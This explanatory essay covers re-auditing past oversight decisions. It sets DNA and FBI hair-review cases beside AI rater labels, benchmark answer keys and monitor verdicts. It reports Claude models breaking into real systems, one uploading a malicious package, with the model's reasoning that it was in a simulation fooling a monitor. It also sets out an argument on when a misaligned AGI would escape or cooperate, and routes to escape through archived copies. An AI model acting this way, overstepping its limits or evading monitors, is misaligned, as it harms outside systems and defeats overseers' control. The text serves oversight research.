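# Re-auditing past oversight decisions with stronger verification tools

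## What it means to re-audit an oversight decision

An oversight decision is a recorded verdict by a person or automated monitor on an AI output or system. Examples include a contractor approving a chatbot's answer, a monitor closing an alert about a coding agent, and a company clearing a new model for release. A re-audit is a later check of such decisions with a tool or method that was not available at the time. Re-audits have a longer history in criminal justice, because DNA testing arrived after courts had decided many cases that it could have settled.

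In December 1982 a Virginia jury convicted Marvin Anderson, aged 18, of rape, abduction, sodomy and robbery, and he was sentenced to 210 years. The state laboratory had examined the evidence using serology, the typing of blood and other body fluids, but learned nothing useful. According to *Marvin Anderson*, a profile by the Innocence Project, the legal organisation that took up his case, a DNA test of surviving evidence excluded him in 2001, and a search of Virginia's database of convicted offenders matched two other men. The governor pardoned him in 2002.

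The AI counterpart is much smaller in scale. A user asked a chatbot for articles on road-reporting systems for a student project, and the chatbot listed five titles, attributed to bodies such as the Institute of Transportation Engineers. A human rater gave the answer 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, and the score went into HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training language models. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) could not verify the citations. They showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro this answer beside a similar one that also relied on unverifiable studies but had scored only 1. Gemini judged that the score of 4 was wrong.

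A DNA profile is a measurement that does not depend on how the victim, the police or the jury reasoned in 1982. Gemini, by contrast, gave a second opinion on the same text that the rater read. The researchers also searched for the citations themselves and failed to find them, which is probably better evidence than Gemini's opinion.

### Decisions that can be rechecked

Approvals of model outputs are the most plentiful kind of oversight decision to re-audit. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early re-audit of such approvals at OpenAI. The team ran CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, over a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer found that the problem substantially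 lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a substantially lower rating. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the reviewers read the critiques before judging, so it is not an error rate for "flawless" ratings in general.

A preference label records which of two answers a person thought better, and developers train models on large numbers of these labels. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. In one test pair, a user who has had a few drinks believes he is fine to drive. One reply advises against driving if he feels drunk and offers to call an Uber. The other suggests that he try driving first, as a test, and the labeller chose that one. A reader can see the mistake without a 2026 model, but someone first had to find the pair among 8,552. The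 method of Song and colleagues helped by narrowing the search to 450 pairs.

The answer keys of benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, are also oversight decisions. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, notes that publishers rarely revisit the keys after release and that later benchmarks copy them, errors included. Even a carefully checked benchmark can contain flaws. SWE-bench is a set of programming problems on which automatic tests decide whether a model's fix passes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems in 2024 and kept 500. OpenAI later audited 138 of those 500, which its model o3 had not solved consistently, and still found flaws. It then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding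 evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which used an analysis pipeline to flag suspect problems from models' attempts and failure traces.

Closed alerts are harder to illustrate because companies seldom publish them. The nearest case comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The incidents were found by scanning stored transcripts, which record the prompts, written reasoning, actions and results of an AI run. Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on these runs. They would not have flagged the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated that description as true.

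The same incidents also provide an example of a safety verdict on whole models. On July 30, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures because it thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had read the transcripts more closely, rerun the models from chosen points with altered evidence, and examined their internal activity. It now judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

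### Two mistakes and two error rates

A past decision can fail in two directions. A wrong approval passes something faulty; a wrong rejection faults something sound. SWE-bench tests so narrow that they fail a correct fix produce wrong rejections, and the rater of the road-reporting answer made a wrong approval. Suppose that a rater judged 1,000 answers, of which 100 were in fact faulty:

| | Answer was sound | Answer was faulty | Total |
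|---|---|---|---|
| Rater approved it | 810 (correct approval) | 40 (wrong approval) | 850 |
| Rater rejected it | 90 (wrong rejection) | 60 (correct rejection) | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The rater wrongly approved 40 answers, which is 4.7% of its 850 approvals and 40% of the 100 faulty answers. A company could truthfully publish either figure. The 4.7% is useful for deciding whether to trust an approved answer, while the 40% measures how often the rater fails to stop a faulty one. The rater also wrongly rejected 90 answers, which is 60% of its 150 rejections but only 10% of the 900 sound answers.

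The share of approvals that were wrong can also change while the share of faulty answers approved stays the same. If the same rater reviews a harder batch, with 500 faulty answers in 1,000, and still approves 40% of the faulty answers and 90% of the sound ones, he approves 200 faulty answers and 450 sound ones. The share of his approvals that were wrong rises from 4.7% to 31%, although his judgment has not changed. Medical researchers have long dealt with the same effect in diagnostic tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the share of positive results that are right depends on how common the disease is in the people tested, while a test's ability to detect the disease is generally considered stable.

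### What makes a tool stronger

Two of the medical measures, sensitivity and specificity, also apply to the tool that does the rechecking. Sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, and specificity is the share of correct decisions it leaves unflagged. For the 850 approvals in the table, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 32 of the 40 wrong ones and 81 of the 810 correct ones. Only 32 of its 113 flags would be real errors, so anyone who acted on the flags without checking them would be wrong most of the time. At 99% specificity, the number of false flags would drop to about eight.

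A high hit rate among flagged items therefore means that most flags are correct, but it is weak evidence of sensitivity, the share of all bad items that the tool catches. Land used the answers of 114 models to find suspect items in seven benchmarks, and 81% of the flagged items proved mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the unflagged ones. If such a tool flagged 50 items in a benchmark of 1,000 at these rates, it would catch about 40 bad items and miss about 28 among the other 950, for a sensitivity near 60%.

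A verification tool's sensitivity and specificity depend on the kind of decision it is checking, and general capability does not guarantee that either is high. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, in 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. The researchers agreed with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of agentic work. With 92 pairs, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank the models. Still, skill at coding seems a poor reason to let Opus 5 overrule a past human verdict on a research proposal.

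The remaining requirement is that the tool's mistakes be independent of the first judge's, because a re-audit cannot detect correlated errors, the mistakes that both make. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which an old test detects 50 of 100 infected patients and a new test detects 80. If the tests err independently, the new one detects 40 of the 50 patients the old one caught and 40 of the 50 it missed. If their results among the infected instead have a correlation of 0.4, the new test detects 48 of the 50 the old one caught. Anyone using the old test as the reference standard would then estimate the new test's sensitivity at 96%, when it is really 80%.

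If 48 of the new test's 80 detections are patients whom the old test also caught, the new test finds only 32 of the 50 whom the old test missed, a sensitivity of 64%. That is the sensitivity that matters for a re-audit, because rechecking old approvals means looking for the cases that the first check missed.

Language models share mistakes, so adding judges helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It found more overlap between models that are individually accurate, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a panel of ten models. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n −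 1)r), where n is the size of the panel and r is the correlation. For this panel it gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges.

Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, may not avoid shared errors, even though two models can reach the same answer by different internal routes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models (2026)* tested pairs of models that judged the same factual claims. The errors of probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity, were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers, and harder to detect. So a company that rechecks its old monitor's verdicts with its own newest model could make the check more sensitive but less independent.

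### Was it true, was it reasonable, did it do harm?

People who hear that a past decision was wrong tend to hear three accusations at once. Keeping them separate helps because the evidence for each is different.

The new tool addresses whether the verdict was true, but often only in part. A DNA test can establish whose cells are on a swab, but that alone does not establish who committed the crime. For that reason, a study of old Virginia convictions, summarised in the US National Institute of Justice's *Research on DNA's Role in Uncovering Wrongful Convictions* (2012), counted exclusions that supported exoneration separately from those that did not. For AI decisions, there may be no fact as firm as a DNA match. A preference label can be a matter of taste, in which case a re-audit has nothing to correct.

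Whether the verdict was reasonable depends on what the judge knew or could have found out at the time. The absence of DNA testing excuses only a little of what happened to Anderson. His photograph was the only one in colour among those the victim saw, and he was the only man from those photographs in the line-up that followed. His lawyers declined to call the owner of the attacker's bicycle, who said that another man, John Otis Lincoln, had stolen it half an hour before the crime. In 1988 Lincoln confessed under oath, and the original judge let the conviction stand.

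The rater of the road-reporting answer could have looked up the titles, though the dataset entry does not show how much time he had. Gemini's ruling described the high score as lazy, but the researchers had asked in their instructions whether the rater "lazily" missed the error, so the word is poor evidence of how hard he tried. Anthropic concedes that in July it relied on Claude's statements to make claims about Claude's beliefs that were too strong, and explains that it had wanted to disclose quickly.

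The harm at issue is the harm caused by the mistaken verdict, not by the thing it judged. Anderson spent 15 years in prison and four on parole because of his conviction. The Claude models had already broken into the outside systems before Anthropic gave its July verdict, so the verdict did not cause that damage. The harm from mistaken training labels is spread across many labels, and measuring it takes an experiment. Song and colleagues trained one model on the original HH-RLHF dataset and another on a version with the labels that Gemini faulted reversed or deleted. Accuracy on the full test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96%, a modest gain based on one training run for each version.

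Wrong labels in the test set cause a different problem, because a model loses points for giving the better answer. Three models' answers differed from the human label about 37% of the time overall, and 73% to 83% of the time on the labels that Gemini had flagged as wrong. The researchers acknowledge that some of this agreement between the models and Gemini may come from biases that language models share.

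### The steps of a re-audit

1. Keep the archive, meaning the stored material on which a later check depends: transcripts, labels and model weights, or physical samples and case files. Officials had told Anderson's lawyers that the evidence no longer existed. Swabs survived because a laboratory worker had left them in a notebook, against policy.
2. Choose the cases. A random sample can support an estimate for all the decisions it came from. A for-cause review, which takes cases where something already suggests a problem, finds more errors for the effort and cannot support that estimate.
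3. Check them with the new tool, and send what it flags to adjudication, the final human or expert ruling on whether the decision was really wrong. Some re-tests will be indeterminate. A determinate result is one that can say whether the original decision was right.
4. Calculate how many decisions were wrong, with allowance for the tool's own misses and false flags, and state which of the two error rates the figure is.
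5. Disclose the result to the people whom the errors affected and to those who relied on the decisions.
6. Correct what can still be corrected. This is remediation, and it ranges from reversing a preference label, which takes seconds, to retraining or withdrawing a model that many people already use.

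## What must be kept for a later check to be possible

Anthropic could revise its July verdict on the Claude break-ins because it still had the records of the runs. Rereading a run requires only the stored text, but restarting it with altered evidence or examining the model's internal activity also requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input.

### What each record allows

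| What survives | What a later checker can do |
|---|---|
| The final answer | Grade the answer again |
| The full transcript | Judge how the model behaved on the way to the answer |
| The transcript and the original weights | Replay the run and recompute the model's internal activity |
| The weights and a saved copy of the environment | Run the task again, with changes if wanted |
| The overseer's instructions and stated reasons | Judge whether the overseer's verdict was reasonable |

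A final answer may not show how the model reached it. If a coding agent looked up the solution instead of working it out, its code may be flawless, and only the transcript will contain the search. A later check therefore needs the complete transcript, including the hidden instructions, tool results and written reasoning. Some developers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so a customer's copy can be less complete than the developer's.

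A checker can replay a language model's computation by feeding the recorded tokens (words or parts of words) back through the same weights. The model originally picked each token partly at random, but the record already contains those choices, so the network computes nearly the same internal values as it did the first time. Those values therefore don't need to be stored. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 values per layer produces a million values for each token, which take up about two megabytes, compared with a few bytes for the text. The weights must come from the exact version that ran, because a successor would compute different values from the same transcript.

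Reruns are new attempts, so they can show how often a model misbehaves in a given situation, which a single transcript cannot. They require the files, software and simulated services that the model originally had access to. Live websites are a problem because nobody can restore them to their earlier state.

The records needed to judge the overseer, such as how much time the rater of the road-reporting answer had, are probably the easiest to neglect. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies asked for proof of human oversight tend to produce an organisational chart. It recommends documenting instead the named reviewer, their authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For an automated monitor, the equivalents are its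 weights, its prompt and the score at which it raised an alert. Without them, a later checker who finds a missed incident cannot tell whether the monitor was too weak to detect it or had been instructed to ignore it.

### How the Virginia samples survived

Virginia's crime laboratory normally returned biological evidence to the authorities after testing, and they destroyed it after a few years, except in death penalty cases. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *She Taped Their Innocence Inside Her Crime Lab Files*, Mary Jane Burton, a serologist there from 1973 to 1987, cut the tip off each swab she had tested, taped it to a lab sheet, and taught her trainees to save a piece of whatever they tested. These samples were kept in paper case files, separate from the knives and clothing, so they survived when the other evidence was destroyed.

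Deanne Dabbs, one of Burton's trainees, recalled that Burton kept evidence in her files because she liked to have something physical to show a jury, though some people have since credited her with foresight. Burton died in January 1999. Two years later, the laboratory's director, Paul Ferrara, searched Marvin Anderson's file for a note of where the evidence had gone and found the tip of the swab.

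The state eventually searched all its files from the period. Roman, Walsh and colleagues (2012) report in *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* that about 3,000 of more than 534,000 case files still held physical evidence. About 2,100 of those had a known suspect, and 740 had a felony conviction. Restricting the set to sexual assaults and killings left 634 cases with 715 convictions.

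Often too little evidence survived for a clear result. Burton's tests had probably used up some of the DNA, and in some cases the laboratory had no sample from the convicted man to compare with the profile it obtained. Results were indeterminate for 465 of the 715 convictions.

Even a clear DNA result had to be read with the rest of the case file, for instance to establish whether the stained clothing was connected to the assault. The laboratory's papers often didn't show this, so Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues sought court records in 56 Virginia courthouses for *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction* (2017). Seven of the courthouses no longer had the files. The team couldn't get court files for ten convictions in which DNA had excluded the convicted person, and had to leave the earlier classifications unchanged.

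Evidence that survives by accident can be a biased sample if the reason it survived is related to whether the verdicts were right. If only death penalty evidence had survived, as the state's practice provided, the sample would have been limited to capital cases, which police and courts handle differently. If clerks had kept evidence for the prisoners who protested loudest, the sample would probably have contained too many wrongful convictions. But Burton saved her scraps during testing, for reasons unrelated to how the case turned out. Laboratory staff also told Roman and colleagues that cases went to examiners at random and that nobody routinely got the hard ones. Walsh and colleagues therefore call the result a "nearly unbiased sample" of convictions from the time.

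The claim of random assignment rests on what staff remembered more than 20 years later, which seems its weakest point. The sample also doesn't represent convictions in which nobody collected biological evidence. It was missing some of the clearest errors too, because the state had already tested several of Burton's files, including Anderson's, and the 2012 study left those exonerations out. Walsh and colleagues put five of them back. In both studies, the rate of possible wrongful convictions depends heavily on how one counts the indeterminate results.

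To save space or protect privacy, an AI company might choose to keep the transcripts that its monitor flagged and delete those that the monitor cleared. A later check could not find any transcripts that the monitor had wrongly cleared, because they would have been deleted.

### Retention rules and practice in 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Article 19, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says providers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which summarises the duties of organisations that use such systems, gives the same minimum.

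Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order operators under its supervision to keep whatever it needs to check compliance.

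Keeping records for six months would be enough to investigate a complaint, but that is short for a re-audit, which can't be done until a better tool exists. The swab in Anderson's file had to be kept for 19 years. An automatically generated log may also not record why a human reviewer approved what he saw.

Commercial contracts often allow less than six months. OpenAI ordinarily removes the inputs and outputs of its API, the service through which businesses build on its models, from its logs after 30 days. Customers with a zero-retention contract can have nothing logged. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* states that, since 9 June 2026, the company has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that had arranged zero retention.

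Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of one forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through, and each version looks ordinary on its own. *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports this explanation and the commercial fight over the rule. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a safety system that would retain no customer data. The next day, Anthropic said that customers could hold the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage.

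Anthropic then developed a system that runs automated monitoring on customers' clouds, as TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reported in September. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by late November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies increasingly want guaranteed control of their data, so this pressure is unlikely to ease. For a re-audit, customer storage is better than no storage, but Anthropic would hold the weights and each customer the transcripts, so neither could replay a run alone.

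On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete (*In re OpenAI*, 2025). OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers. The order excluded ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers, and it did not affect zero-retention traffic, which left no logs to preserve.

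OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and a court order made that official on 9 October, as described in Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. Later that month, OpenAI said it still held limited user data from April to September. Only a small legal and security team can open this data, and only to meet legal obligations, so it can't be used to recheck old safety decisions.

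Model weights raise fewer privacy problems and are cheap to keep. Storing a model of a few terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, or perhaps $10,000 over 30 years with spare copies, a tiny fraction of the price of training it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists.

An outsider cannot easily check such a promise, but cryptography can partly solve this problem. When a company archives a model, it registers a short digital fingerprint of the file. From time to time it publishes a proof, computed from the file, that it still has the data matching the fingerprint. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights. A company could register a file of zeros and still produce valid proofs, so an auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file is the model people actually used.

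### Privacy and sealed logs

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and businesses paste in confidential code. A stored conversation can leak, an employee can misuse it, and a court can demand it. When OpenAI opposed the preservation order, it argued that keeping deleted chats broke its commitments to users. That is a serious objection to any long-lived archive, because a promise to delete means little if the company quietly makes an exception for future research.

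After refusing a first request to preserve everything, Judge Wang had looked for a compromise at a hearing in January 2025, asking whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. Some writers on AI safety have proposed sealing logs instead of deleting them. A company would encrypt each log and split the key among several organisations, so that none could read it alone. They would combine their parts only for an agreed purpose, such as a re-audit. In another version, nobody holds the key, and opening the log takes a computation too large for today's computers but feasible for later ones.

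Splitting the key among several holders suits re-audits better than a computational lock. Nobody can predict when there will be enough computing power to open a computational lock, and anyone who has that power can then read the logs, including people who shouldn't. Key-holders can insist on a purpose and a time for opening them. But key-holders can also collude, or a court can compel them, so a sealed log remains riskier for the user than a deleted one. A company also can't watch for misuse in logs it can't open, so it would have to finish its live monitoring before sealing them.

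Keeping fewer conversations would answer more of the objection. If a company seals a random 1% of a million conversations and deletes the rest on schedule, it still has 10,000 from which to estimate how often its monitor was wrong. It must draw the sample before anyone knows which conversations look suspicious. Letting users withdraw their conversations would be kinder to them, but it could bring back the bias that Virginia avoided if people more often delete the conversations that went badly. A small sample will also miss most rare incidents, and an investigator needs the full archive to find those.

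### Whether a later check changes behaviour now

An archive might also prevent mistakes, if overseers expect someone to reopen their decisions. Suppose a reviewer can save time worth $20 to him by closing an alert without reading it, but loses $2,000 if his employer finds out. Ordinary spot checks alone would catch him 0.5% of the time, so his expected penalty is $10, which is less than the $20 he gains.

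Now the company announces that it will keep every record and recheck all closed alerts in three years with a better tool. Suppose that 2% of the alerts are real, that the tool will catch 80% of the real ones, and that there is an even chance that the reviewer will still be there to penalise. The re-audit adds an expected penalty of:

0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $16

The total comes to about $26, and reading the alert becomes the better choice. The 2% matters because a re-audit of verdicts cannot catch a reviewer who carelessly skipped a false alarm, since his verdict was still right.

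The effect disappears easily. If the company deletes its records after 30 days, the expected penalty falls back to $10. If the reviewer cares only half as much about a loss three years away, the re-audit adds $8 and the total is $18, so he skips the alert. A larger penalty would make checking the alert worthwhile again, but if the company rechecks only closed alerts, the reviewer's safest choice is to escalate everything, and wrong rejections multiply. He may also stop writing down his reasons. The re-audit also can't influence him unless he knows about the archive. The police and prosecutors in Anderson's case could not have feared a test that did not exist, on a swab they did not know Burton had kept.

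For AI systems, the best-known version of the argument relies on reward more than punishment. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* (mako yass, 2024) considers an artificial general intelligence whose makers have not yet discovered that its goals differ from theirs. It can try to escape, or it can help with research that will eventually expose it. If developers delete every misaligned system they find, helping them leads to certain deletion, and even a risky escape looks better. Archiving the system instead lets them reward its help later, when they can better judge what that help was worth.

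Suppose the system values a successful escape at 100, thinks an attempt has a 10% chance of success, and expects to be deleted if it fails, which it values at 0. Trying to escape is then worth 10. Under a deletion policy, cooperation is worth 0, so the system tries to escape. Under an archive policy, its choice depends on what it wants. The essay is about systems that get most of what they could ever want from a small amount of resources. If such a system values a modest reward at 90 and thinks there is a 50% chance that people will keep their word, cooperation is worth 45, so it cooperates. A system that wants as much as it can get might value the same reward, say 1% of what it could seize, at only 1. Cooperation is then worth 0.5, so it still tries to escape.

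According to the essay, there is only a fairly small chance that all its conditions will hold. Satisfying the system must take few resources, and the system must not mind being stored and restarted on other hardware. Developers must be able to catch some escape attempts but not all, and must lack a reliable way of detecting misalignment directly. The essay still recommends archiving because it costs almost nothing.

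Commenters on the essay warned that a stored copy of a system makes escape easier, because the system could build a helper that takes over and then releases the original. A rival AI could also promise to revive the archived system in return for its help, and the system might find that promise more believable than the developers'. The essay suggests keeping the archive on machines that cannot send large amounts of data out, which protects against theft but does little once a hostile system controls the building that houses them.

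The threat of later detection works in fewer cases. It can influence a system only if the system expects its transcript to survive, expects a future tool to expose what it did, and cares about what happens to it afterwards. The system must also weigh consequences before it acts, so a penalty years away would do little to prevent recklessness like that of the Claude models in the break-ins.

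## How the choice of cases distorts the result

A re-audit rarely covers every past decision. Some records no longer exist, nobody has a reason to reopen most of the others, the reviewers' rules exclude some, and some re-tests are inconclusive. Each of these filters distorts the measured error rate if it removes a larger or smaller share of the wrong decisions than of the right ones.

Suppose an automated monitor closed 10,000 alerts, 200 of them wrongly, for a true error rate of 2%. The company kept a random half of the records, leaving 100 wrong closures and 4,900 right ones. Its staff reopen only the alerts that drew a complaint or looked odd, which are 40 of the wrong closures and 98 of the right ones. They then limit the review to one product, which halves the groups to 20 and 49. The re-test is conclusive for 16 of the 20 wrong closures, because an attack is usually obvious once someone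 reads the transcript, but for only 20 of the 49 right ones, because it is harder to establish that nothing happened.

The company has found 16 errors in 36 settled cases, or 44%. Its arithmetic is right, but the figure is 22 times the true rate. Of the 200 wrong closures, 184 remain undiscovered. The random deletion and the limit to one product reduced the number of errors found but did not change the rate. Most of the distortion came from selecting cases by suspicion, which kept 40% of the surviving wrong closures and 2% of the right ones.

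### Which way each filter pushes

Records seldom disappear at random. Virginia has been reviewing old trial testimony about microscopic hair comparisons by its state laboratory's examiners. The Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *Update from the Microscopic Hair Comparison Case Review Subcommittee* lists 1,417 cases identified, 49 transcripts reviewed and 23 letters notifying people that an examiner had overstated the evidence. Two of the letters concerned Mary Jane Burton, whose saved swabs made the state's DNA re-audit possible. Many of the 1,417 cases had ended in dismissals, acquittals or guilty pleas. Cases that went to trial had a transcript only if the defendant had appealed, and court reporters generally had to keep their records for only ten years.

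The 49 transcripts therefore come from contested trials in which an examiner answered questions aloud, and overstatement is probably more common there than in the other cases. One way to test for this bias is to find some of the missing records and check whether they differ. When the US Government Accountability Office audited how the FBI monitors its examiners' testimony, it independently sought transcripts from 2011 to 2015 that the FBI had been unable to obtain, according to its report *FBI Laboratory*.

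Choosing cases by suspicion or complaint raises the error rate among the cases reviewed, and it favours mistakes that someone notices and wants corrected. An innocent man in prison has good reason to ask for a DNA test, but a guilty man who was acquitted will keep quiet. A chatbot user notices when a filter blocks a harmless question, but may never find out that the citations in an answer were invented. Complaints can also direct reviewers to the wrong cases. When Virginia told its prisoners about the hair review in 2018, more than 30 wrote in, but only a handful of their trials had included hair testimony.

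Selecting cases by a model's failures can skew an audit in the same way as selecting them by complaints. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently and left out the other 362. Problems with tests so narrow that they reject correct fixes tend to be among the 138, because models keep failing them, while problems with tests so lax that they accept faulty fixes tend to be among the 362, because models pass them. The audit was therefore much more likely to find wrong rejections than wrong approvals.

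Rules about which cases to review can raise or lower the measured error rate. A review limited to convictions cannot find wrong acquittals. Reviewers may also exclude whole categories of case, as a 1996 US Justice Department task force on the FBI Laboratory and a British review of closed cases both did. Such an exclusion leaves the measured rate unchanged only if errors are equally common inside and outside the excluded category, and the reviewers can't know that without looking at some of the excluded cases.

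The direction of the bias from indeterminate results depends on how the reviewer counts them. Counting Virginia's 465 indeterminate convictions as correct can make the error rate too low, because some of them may have been wrong. Leaving them out over-represents whichever kind of conviction, correct or wrongful, is easier to settle.

### The FBI hair comparison review

Before laboratories routinely tested hair for DNA, examiners compared hairs by eye. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023), a study for the National Registry of Exonerations, describes the method. An examiner compared a crime-scene hair with about 50 hairs from a suspect on more than 20 characteristics and decided whether they were "consistent". Nobody knew how many other people's hair would also have been consistent, so an examiner could properly testify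 that the suspect might be the source, but not that he was the source or how likely that was.

Between 2009 and 2012, DNA testing cleared three men whom juries had convicted partly on the testimony of FBI hair examiners. In July 2012, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases with two organisations that usually oppose them in court, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The four defined three kinds of erroneous testimony: claiming that a hair could only have come from one person, stating how probable or rare a match was, and citing the thousands of hairs the examiner had studied as evidence of his accuracy.

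The reviewers kept cases from before 2000 in which an examiner had linked a hair to the defendant, the link mattered to the case, the court had convicted, and nobody had tested DNA. Cole and colleagues assembled the figures from two partial releases:

| | March 2015 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with FBI hair comparison | 21,700 | 23,557 |
| Cases selected for review | about 3,000 | 3,499 |
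| Trial transcripts reviewed in which the testimony counted against the defendant | 268 | 484 |
| Transcripts with an erroneous statement | 257 (96%) | 450 (93%) |
| Laboratory reports reviewed | not published | 1,729 |
| Reports with an erroneous statement | not published | 856 (50%) |

The four organisations announced the first results in April 2015, when the FBI had reviewed about 500 of the nearly 3,000 cases. According to NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), 26 of the 28 FBI analysts had made erroneous statements in testimony or reports. Defendants had received death sentences in 35 of the 268 trials, and 33 of those 35 trials contained errors. Nine of these 35 defendants had already been executed.

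The reviewers read what FBI examiners had told juries and compared it with the limits agreed in 2012. They did not re-examine any hairs, although the headlines that followed gave many readers the impression that the FBI had matched the wrong hairs 96% of the time. An examiner could overstate a correct match to a guilty defendant, so the 96% figure is compatible with any rate of false matches or wrongful convictions.

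Simon Cole and the sociologist Troy Duster, writing in Contexts' *Microscopic Hair Comparison and the Sociology of Science*, attribute the figure to a change of standard. The FBI had defended such testimony for years, and when it changed its mind, thousands of statements it had regarded as accurate became inaccurate without any new experiment. This is largely right, but the standard was older than their account suggests. Barry Gaudette, a prominent hair researcher, held as early as 1976 that an examiner should not name one person as the source, and senior FBI representatives accepted this by 1985, so the FBI's examiners could have known not to do it.

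DNA testing provides the closest thing to a rate of false matches. *Hair Microscopy* (2018), by the Committee for Public Counsel Services, the public defenders' agency in Massachusetts, cites FBI tests in which 11% of the hairs that examiners had called similar came from different people. Even those were not necessarily careless mistakes, because two people's hair can look alike under a microscope.

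The 96% figure also describes only trials, but about 95% of felony cases end in a guilty plea or a dismissal and leave no transcript of an expert's testimony. When the FBI reviewed written reports, it found erroneous statements in only half. Of the 2,213 transcripts and reports combined, 1,306 (59%) contained erroneous statements.

Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. In Emerson Stevens's case, Myron Scholberg, a former FBI examiner, had written that a hair resembled the victim's and "could have originated from her". In court he added that it had "a unique pattern". Spoken testimony is also longer than a report, which gives examiners more chances to exaggerate. The gap may also partly reflect which cases reach a jury. The other evidence in those cases is often inconclusive, and that is when examiners are most tempted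 to exaggerate.

Cole and colleagues studied wrongful convictions by starting with 125 exonerated people against whom prosecutors had used hair comparison. FBI analysts had testified in 19 of these cases. In the cases with state and local examiners, 39% of the testimony was erroneous by the FBI's criteria and 61% was "appropriate", typically a statement that the hairs were consistent. Exonerations are also a selected group, and the researchers lacked full transcripts for most of them, so they probably missed some erroneous statements. Still, a reviewer who searched those cases only for overstatement would miss most of the testimony that had helped convict innocent people.

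The review does not appear to have been finished. It stopped in August 2013 after covering about 10% of 2,600 convictions, according to PublicSource's *FBI stopped reviewing convictions after finding widespread forensic flaws*. The FBI blamed a "vigorous debate" with the Justice Department over which standards to apply to such old testimony, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Evidence flaws cited; FBI resumes review*. In July 2014, the department ordered the work to resume on the original terms.

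Missing records then slowed the review. In The Champion's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, NACDL's director, Norman Reimer, named old transcripts as a major obstacle, since some of the trials had taken place more than 30 years earlier. The 2018 figures appeared in a study of the causes of the errors, which the FBI had commissioned from the consultancy ABS Group. By December 2023, the FBI had not announced that the review was complete, nor had it released the case names or the transcripts. Outsiders therefore can't check how the cases the review reached differ from those it did not.

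### Failure screens in AI benchmarks

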